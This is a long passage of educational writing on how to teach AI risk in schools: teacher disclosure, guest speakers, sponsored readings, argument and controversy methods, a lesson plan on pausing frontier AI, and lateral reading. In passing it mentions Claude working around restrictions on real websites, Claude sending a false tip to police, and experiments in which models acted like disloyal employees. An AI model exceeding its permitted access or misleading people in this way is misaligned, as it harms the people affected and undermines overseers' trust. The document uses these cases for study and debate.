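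The same reason could lead teachers to different roles. Some who feared indoctrinating students hid their views, while others avoided the subject. Working teachers also mentioned pressure from parents and colleagues, which none of the studies of trainees reported. Teachers also changed roles with the topic. On health questions such as radiation or genetically modified food, some tried to persuade students in order to protect them. A teacher who believes that AI puts her students' lives in danger could easily do the same.

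The review shows what teachers prefer, not what helps students. Much of it relies on interviews and questionnaires, and Ozcan-Ermis and Hervé warn that teachers may behave differently in class than they report. For example, a teacher can think of herself as neutral while making ironic comments or handing out one-sided materials.

### Whether to disclose a view

Between 2005 and 2009, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied about 1,000 students in 35 classes at 21 schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The researchers gave out questionnaires before and after each course, observed lessons, and interviewed teachers and students.

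Students minded disclosure less than teachers feared. Of 518 students surveyed, 79 percent agreed that it is fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions on the issues in class. In interviews, those who approved of sharing still felt strongly that teachers shouldn't push their views or preach. About half of the 35 teachers surveyed worried that sharing a view would influence students.

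The teachers' worry is the main argument against disclosure, and it applies especially to AI. Most students can't check a claim about how AI systems behave, and the teacher telling them what she believes also marks their work. Her answer can also end a discussion by turning it into an exchange between her and the class. McAvoy describes a teacher, Mr Ford, whose class was split on whether to ban assault rifles. When a student asked for his opinion, he told the class to decide for themselves, then asked someone from each side to stand up and give the best argument for the view they disagreed with.

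In *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion*, twelve secondary teachers in a rural American county responded to Kelly's case for teachers disclosing their own views. They generally rejected it, partly because they couldn't be sure of the tolerant atmosphere that disclosure needs.

The main argument for disclosure is that a silent teacher may influence students anyway. EdCan, a Canadian education network, calls it a category error to confuse neutrality, a personal stance, with impartiality, a way of teaching. A teacher can keep quiet about her beliefs and still steer a class through what she emphasises and leaves out. Hess and McAvoy call one form of this "political seepage". For example, a teacher handing out worksheets might remark that AI companies obviously only talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. Some students will take this as fact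 and others as opinion, and the teacher may not remember saying it. In Hess and McAvoy's study, students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher was sharing her views. If she states her opinion openly, students know what it is and can argue with it.

Other critics doubt that neutrality is even desirable. In *Shifting Out of "Neutral"*, Deirdre Kelly and Minnes Brandes (2001) studied 12 beginning teachers committed to social justice. Kelly and Minnes Brandes want teachers to draw attention to the perspectives of groups with less power. In a unit on AI, the class could hear from people targeted with fake sexual images, as well as from developers and professors. A teacher can do this without telling students how to vote on AI regulation.

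Schools and parents also limit the choice. Wayne Journell, an education professor, told The Hechinger Report that the principle that teachers must not try to influence students' politics has gradually become a belief that they shouldn't share their views at all. *Americans' Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools* (Torres, 2026) found that 57 percent of Americans wanted public schools to promote no particular political views. But when Democrats and Republicans read about a teacher who told his class which presidential candidate he supported, 55 percent disapproved if he backed the other party's candidate and only 35 percent if he backed their own. If the same is true of AI, a teacher whose town shares her opinions may get few complaints even when she is one-sided, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that she is being fair.

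When teaching AI risk, it seems best for a teacher to stay neutral while students are still building their arguments. If they ask for her view near the end of the unit, she should answer honestly, since by then they have other views to compare with hers. McAvoy makes a similar point about Mr Ford, whose students had studied gun law for two weeks and were unlikely to abandon their conclusions because of one remark. The teacher should also say how sure she is and what would change her mind, since she asks the same of her students. In a single lesson with a class of newcomers, she should probably keep her opinion to herself.

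This advice applies research on politics, evolution, climate and similar subjects to AI risk. Hess and McAvoy observed teachers who had already chosen their roles, so their study can't show that a role caused any difference between classes.

### What one speaker did to an audience

Soares's talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 is more direct evidence because it was about AI risk, although most of the audience of about 180 were adults who had left university. After the talk, Greg Kestin questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human values.

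Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares surveyed both before and after, most didn't change their estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent.

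| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 29 | 6 | +6 |

The groups arrived with similar estimates, so the differences between them developed during the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the objections. That is possible, but only two experts changed their estimates, far too few to establish a trend.

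Average confidence also rose, by 0.30 on a five-point scale overall and by 0.80 among people with little prior familiarity. People whose risk estimates rose tended to gain confidence too, although the correlation was modest (0.29). Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of belief updating, meaning that people revised their views in response to what they had heard and felt clearer about the subject afterwards.

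Their reading is reasonable, since learning about a subject often replaces guesswork, but a weak argument from a good speaker would produce the same pattern. If the same newcomers had instead spent an hour with a speaker who thinks AI is a normal technology, they might have left with lower estimates and more confidence. The two events would then have made people surer of opposite conclusions, so at least one would have moved them further from the truth.

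The survey contained no answers that anyone could check, so higher confidence doesn't show better calibration. A newcomer who learns how widely specialists disagree about extinction might sensibly become less sure. The survey also described its highest level of confidence as a "firm, unchangeable view", which no teacher should want students to have about an open question.

It is also hard to say what caused the changes, because the speaker co-wrote the study, attendance was voluntary and there was no control group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a case for danger may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, even anonymously. Still, the newcomers' estimates rose despite Kestin's objections, so a teacher who invites a speaker shouldn't rely on a few challenging questions to balance a one-sided talk.

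### Wording and content in readings

Many critics of AI coverage object to anthropomorphism, or attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to a system. They worry that a reader who sees "the model thinks" will overestimate what AI can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 American adults with no computer science background.

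Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. Four packets explained either language models or recommendation systems (the programs that suggest videos and products), in human-like or plainer wording. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues compared changes in 13 measures, covering responsibility for harm, loss of control, replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

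The wording made little or no immediate difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the 13th. This doesn't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading about AI.

Ninety-seven people read a fifth packet, which contained explicit warnings about AI. On five-point scales, their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and asked different questions about safety testing the second time. The new questions are unlikely to explain the fall in confidence, because readers of the other four packets got the same questions and their confidence rose slightly.

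The warnings left readers' views on who is responsible for harm and on whether AI will replace workers about the same, and the results on loss of control were inconclusive. The study didn't test whether the opinions that did change became more accurate or how long the changes lasted. A separate question for teachers is how such warnings affect students emotionally.

When time is short, a teacher should check the claims in a reading before looking for verbs that describe AI as a person. She may still prefer "the model produced a wrong answer" to "the model lied" because it is more accurate, but removing verbs like "thinks" from a one-sided reading list won't make it balanced.

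### Who writes and pays for the material

The packets also suggest that a teacher searching for readings is likely to find articles by companies that sell AI products or services. Hou and colleagues chose their articles from Google search results, and for the four explanatory packets they looked for texts that were neither for nor against AI. Four of the six articles they chose came from such companies: two from NVIDIA, one from OpenAI and one from Cloudflare. The other two were news features.

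OpenAI's article was a press release for a new model, and it compared the model's performance on difficult tests to that of PhD students. A class could learn something true about language models from it while also absorbing its marketing. After reading the explanatory packets, people rated AI's effect on society 0.05 to 0.13 points more favourably. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but an explanation with no obvious opinion may still shift readers' views.

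The warnings came from a white paper by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times feature about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic article about experiments in which AI models behaved like disloyal employees. The Anthropic article shows that a company can publish warnings as well as sales material. Safety organisations have interests too, though having an interest doesn't make a claim false. They get more attention and donations when people take the danger seriously. Soares is president of one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Harvard event was also a book talk that a bookshop helped to organise.

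Companies also pay for teacher training. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, announced a national academy for AI instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sponsors may want teachers to be well informed, and may also want schools as customers.

Energy companies sponsored lessons long before AI companies did. In 2011 the publisher Scholastic stopped distributing *The United States of Energy*, a set of fourth-grade lessons paid for by the American Coal Foundation. Critics had complained that it presented the advantages of coal but left out the damage from mining and pollution. A teacher who checked every sentence for accuracy could still have missed these omissions. The case doesn't show what the children came to believe, and there is little research on how sponsored material about AI affects students.

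It does suggest looking for what a sponsor had reason to leave out. An AI company might omit present harms or failed tests, and a safety organisation might omit the benefits of AI or the views of experts who think a catastrophe is implausible. It is better to tell students who wrote each text and pair it with one by somebody whose interests differ than to exclude every interested source, because developers hold so much of the evidence.

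### A checklist for readings and speakers

Nobody has tested this checklist as a whole. For a reading list:

- Write next to each text who wrote it, who paid for it and what they gain if readers believe it. Put "unknown" if you can't find out.
- For an open question, include at least two positions in the words of people who hold them. Narayanan and Kapoor could go beside Yudkowsky and Soares, with a third writer who fits neither camp.
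- Don't add an opponent to a settled question just for balance.
- Count pages as well as titles, since a ten-page warning and a half-page reply are not a balanced pair.
- Check what each text leaves out, and its date.
- Ask a colleague to guess your own view from the list. If the guess is right, look again at what you chose.

For a guest speaker:

- Ask about employers, funding and anything the speaker is promoting, including a book, and tell the class before the talk.
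- Have students privately write down an estimate, their confidence in it and their reasons before the speaker arrives.
- Keep the talk short, and prepare objections with the class beforehand.
- Ask the speaker for the strongest argument on the other side and what evidence would change his or her mind.
- Give a good opposing case about the same amount of time, preferably within a week.
- Wait until students have heard both cases before asking for new estimates. Anyone whose estimate has changed should name the evidence that changed it, and "she was really convincing" doesn't count.

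## Running discussions that improve argument

Students who have read both Narayanan and Kapoor and Yudkowsky and Soares will have plenty to say about AI, but many may only repeat the views they came in with. Discussion does generally help students learn. In *How Effective Is Peer Interaction in Facilitating Learning?*, Tenenbaum, Winstone and colleagues (2020) combined 71 studies with 7,103 participants aged 4 to 18 and found that those who worked or talked together learned more than those in other conditions. Whether students also learn to argue better depends on what the teacher has them do while they talk.

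### Five methods

| Method | What students do, in order | What they practise most |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit teaching of argument | Learn the parts of an argument, find them in examples, then write their own on a real dilemma | Backing a claim and answering an objection |
| Case analysis | Read a case, state the question, list known and missing facts, work out who is affected and what they value, compare options, justify one | Noticing other people's interests |
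| Debate | Prepare one side, present it, answer the other side, and let a judge or a vote pick the winner | Defending a position |
| Structured academic controversy | Argue one side in pairs, switch sides, then drop both and write a joint conclusion | Understanding the opposing case |
| Deliberation | Answer questions privately, read a balanced briefing paper, discuss it in small groups, question experts, then answer privately again | Forming their own view with better information |

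A teacher can combine these. Most of the researchers who tested them did, so it is hard to tell which part of a lesson helped.

### Teaching the parts of an argument

The parts of an argument are a claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, an objection and a reply. Suppose a student says that AI companies need outside inspectors because Claude got around restrictions on real websites. She has given a claim and some evidence, and if she knows the parts, she can see for herself that she hasn't explained why inspectors would have caught the problem.

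Zohar and Nemet (2002), in *Fostering students' knowledge and argumentation skills through dilemmas in human genetics*, built this kind of teaching into a genetics unit. Before the unit, about 90 percent of the students could make a simple argument, but only 16.2 percent used correct, specific biology when they did. Afterwards, more of them used it, and the quality of their arguments improved. They also scored significantly higher on a genetics test than a comparison group, so they don't seem to have learned less biology because of the time spent on argument. But the unit included whole-class debates as well as explicit teaching, so the gains may not all have come from naming the parts of an argument.

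In one study, students taught to argue about genetics could also use what they had learned on dilemmas from everyday life. This result would be the most useful one for a teacher of AI risk, because it suggests that a class trained on gene therapy could argue better about AI. However, *Combining debates and reflective activities to develop students' argumentation on socioscientific issues* (Bächtold, Pallarès and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody has replicated it, and that the only new scientific dilemma in the test was also about genetics. The paper also describes a study by Osborne and colleagues in which students had eight lessons on argument over a year. They then argued somewhat better about a new issue, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In longer programmes run by Crowell and Kuhn, students criticised the opposing view only slightly more often after one year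 and significantly more often only after two.

A three-week AI unit is therefore unlikely to turn weak arguers into strong ones, but one simple addition may make their arguments less one-sided. *Learning by Arguing* describes two versions of a course, one with nine sessions over five weeks and one with six hours over two days. It reports that the most effective way to get students to address evidence against their own view was to prompt them to consider it. A teacher can do this by printing "What evidence counts against you?" on every worksheet.

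### Case analysis with stakeholders

In *Fostering Critical Thinking, Reasoning, and Argumentation Skills through Bioethics Education*, Chowning, Griswold and colleagues (2012) tested Bioethics 101, five lessons in which American high school students learned to analyse a case through its facts, its stakeholders (the people a decision affects) and ethical principles such as fairness. Six teachers took a two-week training course and taught the lessons to 323 students. Another six, who had signed up for the next year's course, taught 108 students their usual science lessons.

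All the students then wrote about a severely disabled girl whose parents wanted doctors to limit her growth so they could care for her more easily. A marker who didn't know which students had taken the lessons scored each student's five answers from 1 to 4, regardless of the position the student took. The taught students averaged 10.73 out of 20 and the comparison students 9.16. The difference, about 0.57 standard deviations, would put an average taught student ahead of about 72 percent of the comparison students.

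That is a respectable gain for one or two weeks of teaching, but the lessons may not account for all of it. Chowning and colleagues had to use existing classes rather than assign students at random, and the taught group also had newly trained teachers. Comparison classes that had also taken a pre-test averaged 9.96, while those that hadn't averaged 8.59. This gap is nearly as large as the one between taught and untaught students, and it may reflect practice on the pre-test or differences between the classes.

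The largest gain was on the question about who would be affected and how. The taught group still did poorly at weighing alternatives, averaging 1.9 out of 4. Teachers who use case analysis can therefore expect students to get better at listing stakeholders before they get better at weighing alternatives.

The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would make a good case for an AI unit. Students could discuss whether companies should be allowed to test AI agents on the live internet. They could first meet in groups that each represent one set of stakeholders, such as relatives of a murder victim, the officers who read the tips, the developers, or people who would benefit from a better-tested product. They could then regroup so that each table has one student from each stakeholder group.

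### Debate and reflection

Bächtold and colleagues followed two French classes of students aged 16 to 18 through four debates over two years, on topics such as genetically modified crops, armed drones and animal farming. The students debated by typing on classroom computers, so everyone could contribute at once, and the software kept a record. In a separate session after each debate, they analysed how they had argued.

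Of the 64 students, 34 took part in all four debates. Between the first debate and the last, the share of their points they justified rose from 65 to 79 percent, but this and most of the other changes could have been due to chance. The study had no comparison group. When the same students wrote alone, they gave slightly more justifications by the end but considered fewer aspects of the issue.

Among the 11 students who had justified the fewest points in the first debate, the share of points they justified rose from 43 to 79 percent, a statistically significant increase. Bächtold and colleagues take this as a sign that the sequence helped weaker students. It may have, but students chosen for a poor first performance usually do better the next time even without teaching, because some of them were just having a bad day. The same effect would make the best starters look worse, and their share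 did fall, from 94 to 81 percent.

The earlier studies that Bächtold and colleagues review provide better evidence for reflection. Felton had students aged 12 to 14 hold five debates on capital punishment. Some also used a worksheet to identify the reasons, criticisms and defences in both sides' arguments. Only the students who used the worksheet argued better on a new topic, abortion. In Shi's study, students who reflected on each side's main argument made better use of evidence than students who only debated. None of these topics was AI, but the worksheet takes little time and would work just as well for it.

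Debates can also leave most of the class watching, as happened in a small Swiss study. In *Using the socioscientific issue approach to foster secondary students' argumentation skills*, Smit, Rietz and Büchel (2025) gave 49 ninth-graders seven lessons on the pandemic, ending in a mock television discussion. Each group prepared a role but only one member played it, so 35 students watched, and Smit and colleagues could rate the arguments of only 14.

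Among those 14 students, the only predictor of the quality of a student's arguments was how often the family talked about books at home, which Smit and colleagues used as a rough measure of socioeconomic status. They rated each student only once, at the end, so they couldn't tell who had improved, and with so few students only a very strong relationship would show up. Teaching and other factors may therefore still matter. But the finding does suggest that a live discussion may reward students who are already used to talking this way. Zohar and Dori (2003), in *Higher Order Thinking Skills and Low-Achieving Students*, describe a common belief among teachers that demanding thinking tasks suit only high achievers. A teacher who believes this could easily mistake fluency for good reasoning. Sentence starters, preparation in pairs and a few minutes of writing before anyone speaks should make the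 discussion fairer.

### Structured academic controversy

David and Roger Johnson developed structured academic controversy, which they also call constructive controversy, to keep the energy of a debate without the competition. According to *Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000), students start out confident in a view based on little information. When they hear a good case against it, they become less sure and want to find out more. When they are competing, however, they tend to reject both the other side's ideas and the people who hold them.

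Johnson and colleagues combined the available studies and reported the average advantage of controversy over three alternatives, in standard deviations. The table gives some of their results, with the number of comparisons for each in brackets.

| Outcome | Over debate | Over groups seeking quick agreement | Over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.40 (6) | 0.68 (15) | 0.87 (19) |
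| Reasoning | 1.35 (1) | 0.62 (2) | 0.90 (15) |
| Understanding the other side's perspective | 0.22 (2) | 0.91 (9) | 0.86 (1) |
| Motivation | 0.45 (5) | 0.75 (12) | 0.71 (4) |
| Liking one another | 0.72 (6) | 0.24 (8) | 0.81 (3) |

The most impressive number, 1.35, comes from a single comparison. Controversy's advantage over debate is only 0.22, from two comparisons, for understanding the other side, which switching sides should improve most. The achievement results also varied so much that the average of 0.40 is a poor guide to what to expect in one classroom. There is fairly strong evidence that controversy works better than working alone, but only weak evidence that it works better than a well-run debate.

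The people who developed the controversy method also ran many of the trials. In Smith, Johnson and Johnson's *Can conflict be constructive?*, 84 sixth-graders were randomly assigned to controversy, to groups that avoided disagreement, or to individual study, and the controversy groups did best. But in the same team's *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, 36 engineering students studied hazardous waste and energy for ten days, and the controversy and agreement-seeking groups had similar achievement and attitudes afterward.

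Vollmer, Gockel and Manser (2025), in *Applying constructive controversy*, had 116 university students in 29 small teams follow the procedure for 85 minutes, arguing about whether employers should use time clocks. Students who thought their team had handled the disagreement well said they had learned more. This link was stronger among students who normally avoid conflict, which is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about quiet students. However, the study measured learning only by what students reported, and every team used the method. Self-reports can mislead, as they did with the Swiss ninth-graders, who said they had learned a lot although their average score on the knowledge test fell slightly.

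The epistemic criterion excludes some topics that Johnson and colleagues would allow. They say a teacher can use the method for any topic with two identifiable sides, but a class shouldn't spend an hour arguing about whether criminals use AI for scams, even if the pairs switch sides.

### Deliberation and polls on AI

Deliberation with briefing papers comes from deliberative polling, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced reading and time to discuss it, and survey them again. The aim is to find out what people would think if they had the time and information to consider an issue properly, and participants don't have to win or agree.

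In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method in a forum on AI chatbots with members of the public in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta sells AI products, so a class that looks up the results should also ask who chose the questions and wrote the briefing. Comparing the two surveys shows which policies people came to favour, but not whether they argued better or moved closer to the truth. Reading the briefing may also have caused more of the change than the discussion did.

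A teacher can still borrow the procedure. Having students answer privately before and after the discussion keeps them from simply following their friends, and the small groups give everyone a chance to speak. But a class is not a random sample, so no one can infer from its final vote what an informed public would want.

### Why the pooled results look so good

Badeo and Duque's *The effect of Socio-Scientific Issues (SSI) in teaching science* combined 12 studies and found an average effect of 1.08 standard deviations for SSI teaching. If that were right, an average student taught this way would outperform about 86 percent of students taught in other ways. Sedat Kanadli found almost the same effect, 1.076, in 12 Turkish studies, but on academic achievement rather than argument.

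Other analyses are less favorable. Engelmann, Neuhaus and Fischer combined 30 attempts to teach scientific reasoning in schools and found a medium effect, which by convention means about half a standard deviation. Dewi (2025) combined studies of how SSI teaching affects argument, also 12 of them, and got an average effect of −0.59. A negative effect would mean that the teaching made students worse, but the result was not statistically significant, and results varied so much between studies that the average means very little. Pooled estimates for roughly the same kind of teaching therefore range from very large to negative, depending on which studies and outcomes the reviewers included.

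Small studies are one reason to distrust the largest figures. Suppose a method really improves argument by 0.3 standard deviations, and many researchers each test it by comparing one class of 25 with another. Their results would vary widely by chance, and fewer than one in five would find a statistically significant benefit. The average effect in those studies would be about 0.7. If journals published only those positive results, an extreme case of publication bias, a reviewer who combined the published studies correctly would still get more than twice the true effect. With 200 students in each group, the same selection would raise the average only to about 0.33.

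Tests that closely match the teaching also raise the figures. In the Bioethics 101 study, the marking guide followed the same framework as the lessons. Students who have spent a week listing stakeholders can be expected to do well when a test asks who is affected. That is a fair check of whether they learned the lesson, but thinking of the stakeholders unprompted would be more impressive.

Comparing one taught class with one untaught class has a further problem, because the two may also differ in their teacher, their timetable or how well the students get on. Adding more students from the same two classes doesn't solve it.

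Teachers can reasonably expect a modest improvement from a well-run unit, perhaps half a standard deviation on tasks much like the ones students practised, and less on anything new. Nobody has measured the effect on arguments about AI risk.

### Better arguments and better-calibrated beliefs

The markers in these studies rewarded students for justifying a position, whichever one they chose. This is the right way to mark argument, but it means a high score doesn't indicate whether the student's beliefs are accurate.

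Practice at arguing might make calibration worse, since a student who has spent an hour collecting reasons for one side has more reasons to feel sure of it. Switching sides should reduce this danger, as the Johnsons' theory predicts, but their results don't include a measure of calibration.

In the French classes' first debate, students mentioned uncertainty about the facts or the future 28 times. In the fourth, nobody mentioned either kind, even though the session after the third debate was partly about taking uncertainty into account. Students did still qualify some of their claims, and the change of topic may explain the drop, since the fourth debate was about animal farming, which raised strong moral feelings. But a teacher can't assume that students who argue more will talk more about what they don't know. She has to ask them about it separately, so the lesson below includes a private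 estimate at the beginning and the end.

### A 60-minute controversy on slowing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "Should we slow it down?" is too vague to argue about, because one student will imagine a week's delay and another a permanent ban. A more specific proposal works better:

> Governments should together require AI companies to wait a year before training any system more capable than today's best.

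Whether to adopt the rule is an open value question, but the answer also depends on facts, such as whether governments could enforce it. Students work in groups of four, split into two pairs, though groups of three or five are also fine. The teacher assigns the sides at random and hands out the cards the day before, so that students don't spend the first ten minutes of the lesson reading.

Everyone gets the same facts:

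> In 2025, three leading AI companies released models with extra safeguards, partly because they couldn't rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. It called the overall impact minimal. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of a problem that had been unsolved since 1859. Experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI.
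>
> *Last checked: December 2026*

One pair argues for the wait:

> AI is improving faster than people can test it, and a one-year pause would give outside testers time to catch up. Some mistakes can't be undone. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so only a rule for everyone will work. You may be asked what happens if one country secretly carries on.

The other pair argues against it:

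> Delay also harms people, such as patients who need a medicine that AI could help to find. A delay would give an advantage to anyone who ignores it. People usually make technology safer by using it and fixing its faults, and rules against particular dangers would do more good than stopping everyone. You may be asked what happens if the first serious fault is one that nobody can fix.

The plan below takes less time than the 85 minutes Vollmer and colleagues used, mainly because students read the cards in advance and don't have a second open discussion after the switch.

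| Minutes | Students | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Privately write whether they support the wait, and how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100 percent, that a major AI developer would break the rule within the year | Collects the answers without comment |
| 4–14 | In pairs, choose their two best reasons, the evidence for each and a reply to the question on the card | Checks that both partners have something to say |
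| 14–22 | Each pair presents for three minutes, then the other pair takes a minute to summarise what it heard | Stops anyone who starts arguing during a summary |
| 22–30 | Question and challenge each other's reasons | Asks "How do you know?" and otherwise stays out of it |
| 30–34 | Swap seats and cards, and look for a reason the first pair missed | Reminds them to make the strongest case they can |
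| 34–40 | Each pair argues its new side for three minutes | Asks the original pair whether its best point was included |
| 40–51 | Drop both sides and write a joint conclusion | Asks what evidence would change it |
| 51–56 | Privately answer the opening questions again, with a reason for any change | Makes clear that changing earns no extra marks |
| 56–60 | Two groups read out their conclusions | Points out a disagreement that is still open |

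Swapping seats makes the change of roles obvious, and Vollmer and colleagues had university students do it to help them take the other perspective.

Suppose Ines, who wants strict controls on AI companies, draws the card against the wait, and Callum, who worries about delays to medicine, draws the card for it. By minute 40, each has defended a position they dislike as well as one they hold. Their group could write something like this:

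> We agree that outside testers need more time. Three of us would accept a three-month wait if the companies let testers in, but not a year. Callum wouldn't accept any wait until somebody shows that other countries would join. We would all change our minds if testers found a serious danger that the companies had missed.

Johnson and colleagues ask for a conclusion that everyone can accept. For a value question, letting students record a disagreement, as this group does, is better because pressure to agree can produce sentences like "AI has good and bad sides, so we need a balance." A group that writes this should have to say how long the wait would be and who would bear the burden.

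Several other things can go wrong:

- A pair argues its second side badly on purpose, or turns it into a joke. The original pair should name the point that was left out, and the others should try again.
- Students start keeping score. The teacher can remind them that the group gets one mark for its joint conclusion, and that they should criticise ideas without suggesting that the person who holds them is stupid.
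- Someone invents a statistic. Students may use a fact from the card, a source they can show or a guess, but they have to say when it is a guess.
- One partner does all the talking. The quieter one can present first after the switch.
- The discussion turns entirely to extinction. The teacher can ask what the wait would do about scams or bad medical advice, and whether a different rule would do more.
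- Students ask which side is right. The teacher can wait until after the second private answers, as with other open questions.

The next lesson should start with ten minutes of reflection. Each student marks one reason, one criticism and one reply in the group's notes, then rewrites the weakest of the three. The teacher can also ask each group to find one claim that everybody accepted without evidence. In this lesson, that claim will often be about whether other countries would cheat.

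## Teaching students whom to trust

Most people accept most claims about AI without evidence, as a group of students does when it assumes that other countries would cheat on a pause in AI development. Nobody in the class can rerun a company's safety tests or question the governments concerned. Students have to rely on other people's accounts, so they need to learn how to decide whom to trust.

### The competent outsider

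Feinstein (2011) argued that science lessons would be more useful to people who don't become scientists if schools taught them to be "competent outsiders". A competent outsider recognises when science bears on a decision she faces, and can find and understand the information she needs. Schools usually produce what Feinstein calls "marginal insiders" instead. InformalScience's *Reframing Science Literacy* (2011) explains that these students have glimpsed the content and methods of science but can't connect them with their lives.

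Osborne, Pimentel and colleagues argue in *Science Education in an Age of Misinformation* (2022) that only experts in a field can evaluate one another's claims, so everyone else should ask whether a source is credible before asking whether the claim is true. They call the hope that schools can make people fully independent thinkers "simply a delusion".

*Science literacy in the twenty-first century* (2024) describes an argument about face masks that shows why students need to know whom to trust. The virus that causes COVID-19 is about 0.1 micrometres across, and the holes in an N95 mask are about 5 micrometres, so the mask seems unable to stop the virus. A student who has done well in school science has no reason to doubt this. A specialist knows that the virus travels on much larger droplets, and that small particles move about randomly and hit the fibres on their way through. The argument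 "a language model writes one piece of a word at a time, so it can't plan ahead" also starts from something roughly true, and a student would need specialist knowledge to see that the conclusion doesn't follow.

Still, Osborne and colleagues probably leave students too little to do. In *Outside the pipeline*, Feinstein, Allen and Jenkins (2013) want students to judge claims by the evidence as well as by cues from institutions. Ines didn't need an expert to find out that she had misread the fact card. Students can also check whether an article quotes a report correctly or how many people a survey questioned. They still need to judge the source of claims they can't check, and with AI there are usually many of these.

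### How students judge sources untaught

Students often tell interviewers they would judge information by how credible its source is, but Osborne and colleagues report that in practice they usually ignore the source. In a 2019 survey of 3,446 American high school students, 52 percent said that a Facebook video claiming to show ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries was strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. The video was filmed in Russia, which a quick search would have shown.

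When students did look for signs of credibility, they relied on a site's appearance, its About page and whether its address ended in .org. Anyone can buy a .org address. They also tended to trust a site more the higher it ranked in search results, although companies can pay for a high position.

Misleading websites can fool even intelligent, careful readers. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes earlier research in which professional historians were fooled by suspect websites far more easily than professional fact-checkers were. Schools train students to read a text closely from beginning to end, which works for textbooks because somebody has already vetted them. Reading a misleading website this way gives it more time to persuade them.

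### The steps of lateral reading

Fact-checkers use lateral reading, which means judging a source by leaving it to see what others say about it:

1. Leave the page, usually within 30 seconds, and open a new tab.
2. Search for the organisation or author, not for the claim.
3. Scan the whole page of results before clicking on any of them. (Teachers of the method call this "click restraint".)
4. Find out who is behind the source, what they know about this subject and what they gain if people believe them. Wikipedia is a good place to start.
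5. Go back to the original page only if the source seems worth reading.

For example, large food companies back the International Life Sciences Institute, which describes itself on its website as a nonprofit that provides science to improve health. Education Week (2023) points out that the institute's own site does not reveal that the chocolate maker Mars cut ties with it over "advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021. A search turns up both facts.

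*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested whether schools could teach this, using government classes in the six high schools of one American district. Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025) identifies the district as Lincoln, Nebraska. Teachers trained by the researchers gave 271 students six lessons of about an hour each over three months. Another 228 students had the district's usual government lessons.

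One lesson teaches students that they can learn little about a source by staying on its page, and that appearances can mislead in both directions. The teacher starts with a weak-looking source, the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a .com address, very simple text and bright red donation links. Students look it up in groups and find that it is a well-respected charity that independent evaluators rate as highly cost-effective. The teacher then shows a more impressive-looking source, a health post by a physician with more than 280,000 followers. When students look him up, they find that he sells controversial supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him three times about illegal claims for his products.

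The taught students improved significantly, roughly doubling their scores. Practice on the test can't explain the whole gain, because the other classes took it too. But the taught students still earned only half of the possible points, which Stanford University's headline about how quickly people can learn this doesn't mention. The researchers also designed the lessons and the test, and Google's charitable arm paid for the study.

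Before the main trial, Wineburg and colleagues piloted the lessons with 441 students in another district. They concluded mainly that they should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, so they gave more of the time to lateral reading. A teacher with only two lessons to spare should probably do the same. The method has also worked in Canada. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports gains from a similar curriculum that 2,278 students completed.

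In the tests before and after the lessons, students judged sources on subjects such as climate change, student debt and gun control. The steps should also work for a website about AI risk, but the trial didn't test that.

### Lessons that make students doubt everything

A student who has just learned how many sources mislead people may decide that they all do. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants rated the accuracy of several true and false claims after seeing a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these three.

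In the United States and Poland, nearly all the materials made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. In Hong Kong the effects were similar in direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and colleagues had also written versions meant to avoid this problem, such as tips on spotting bias instead of fake news, but these did no better. When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, both the useful and the harmful effect had disappeared.

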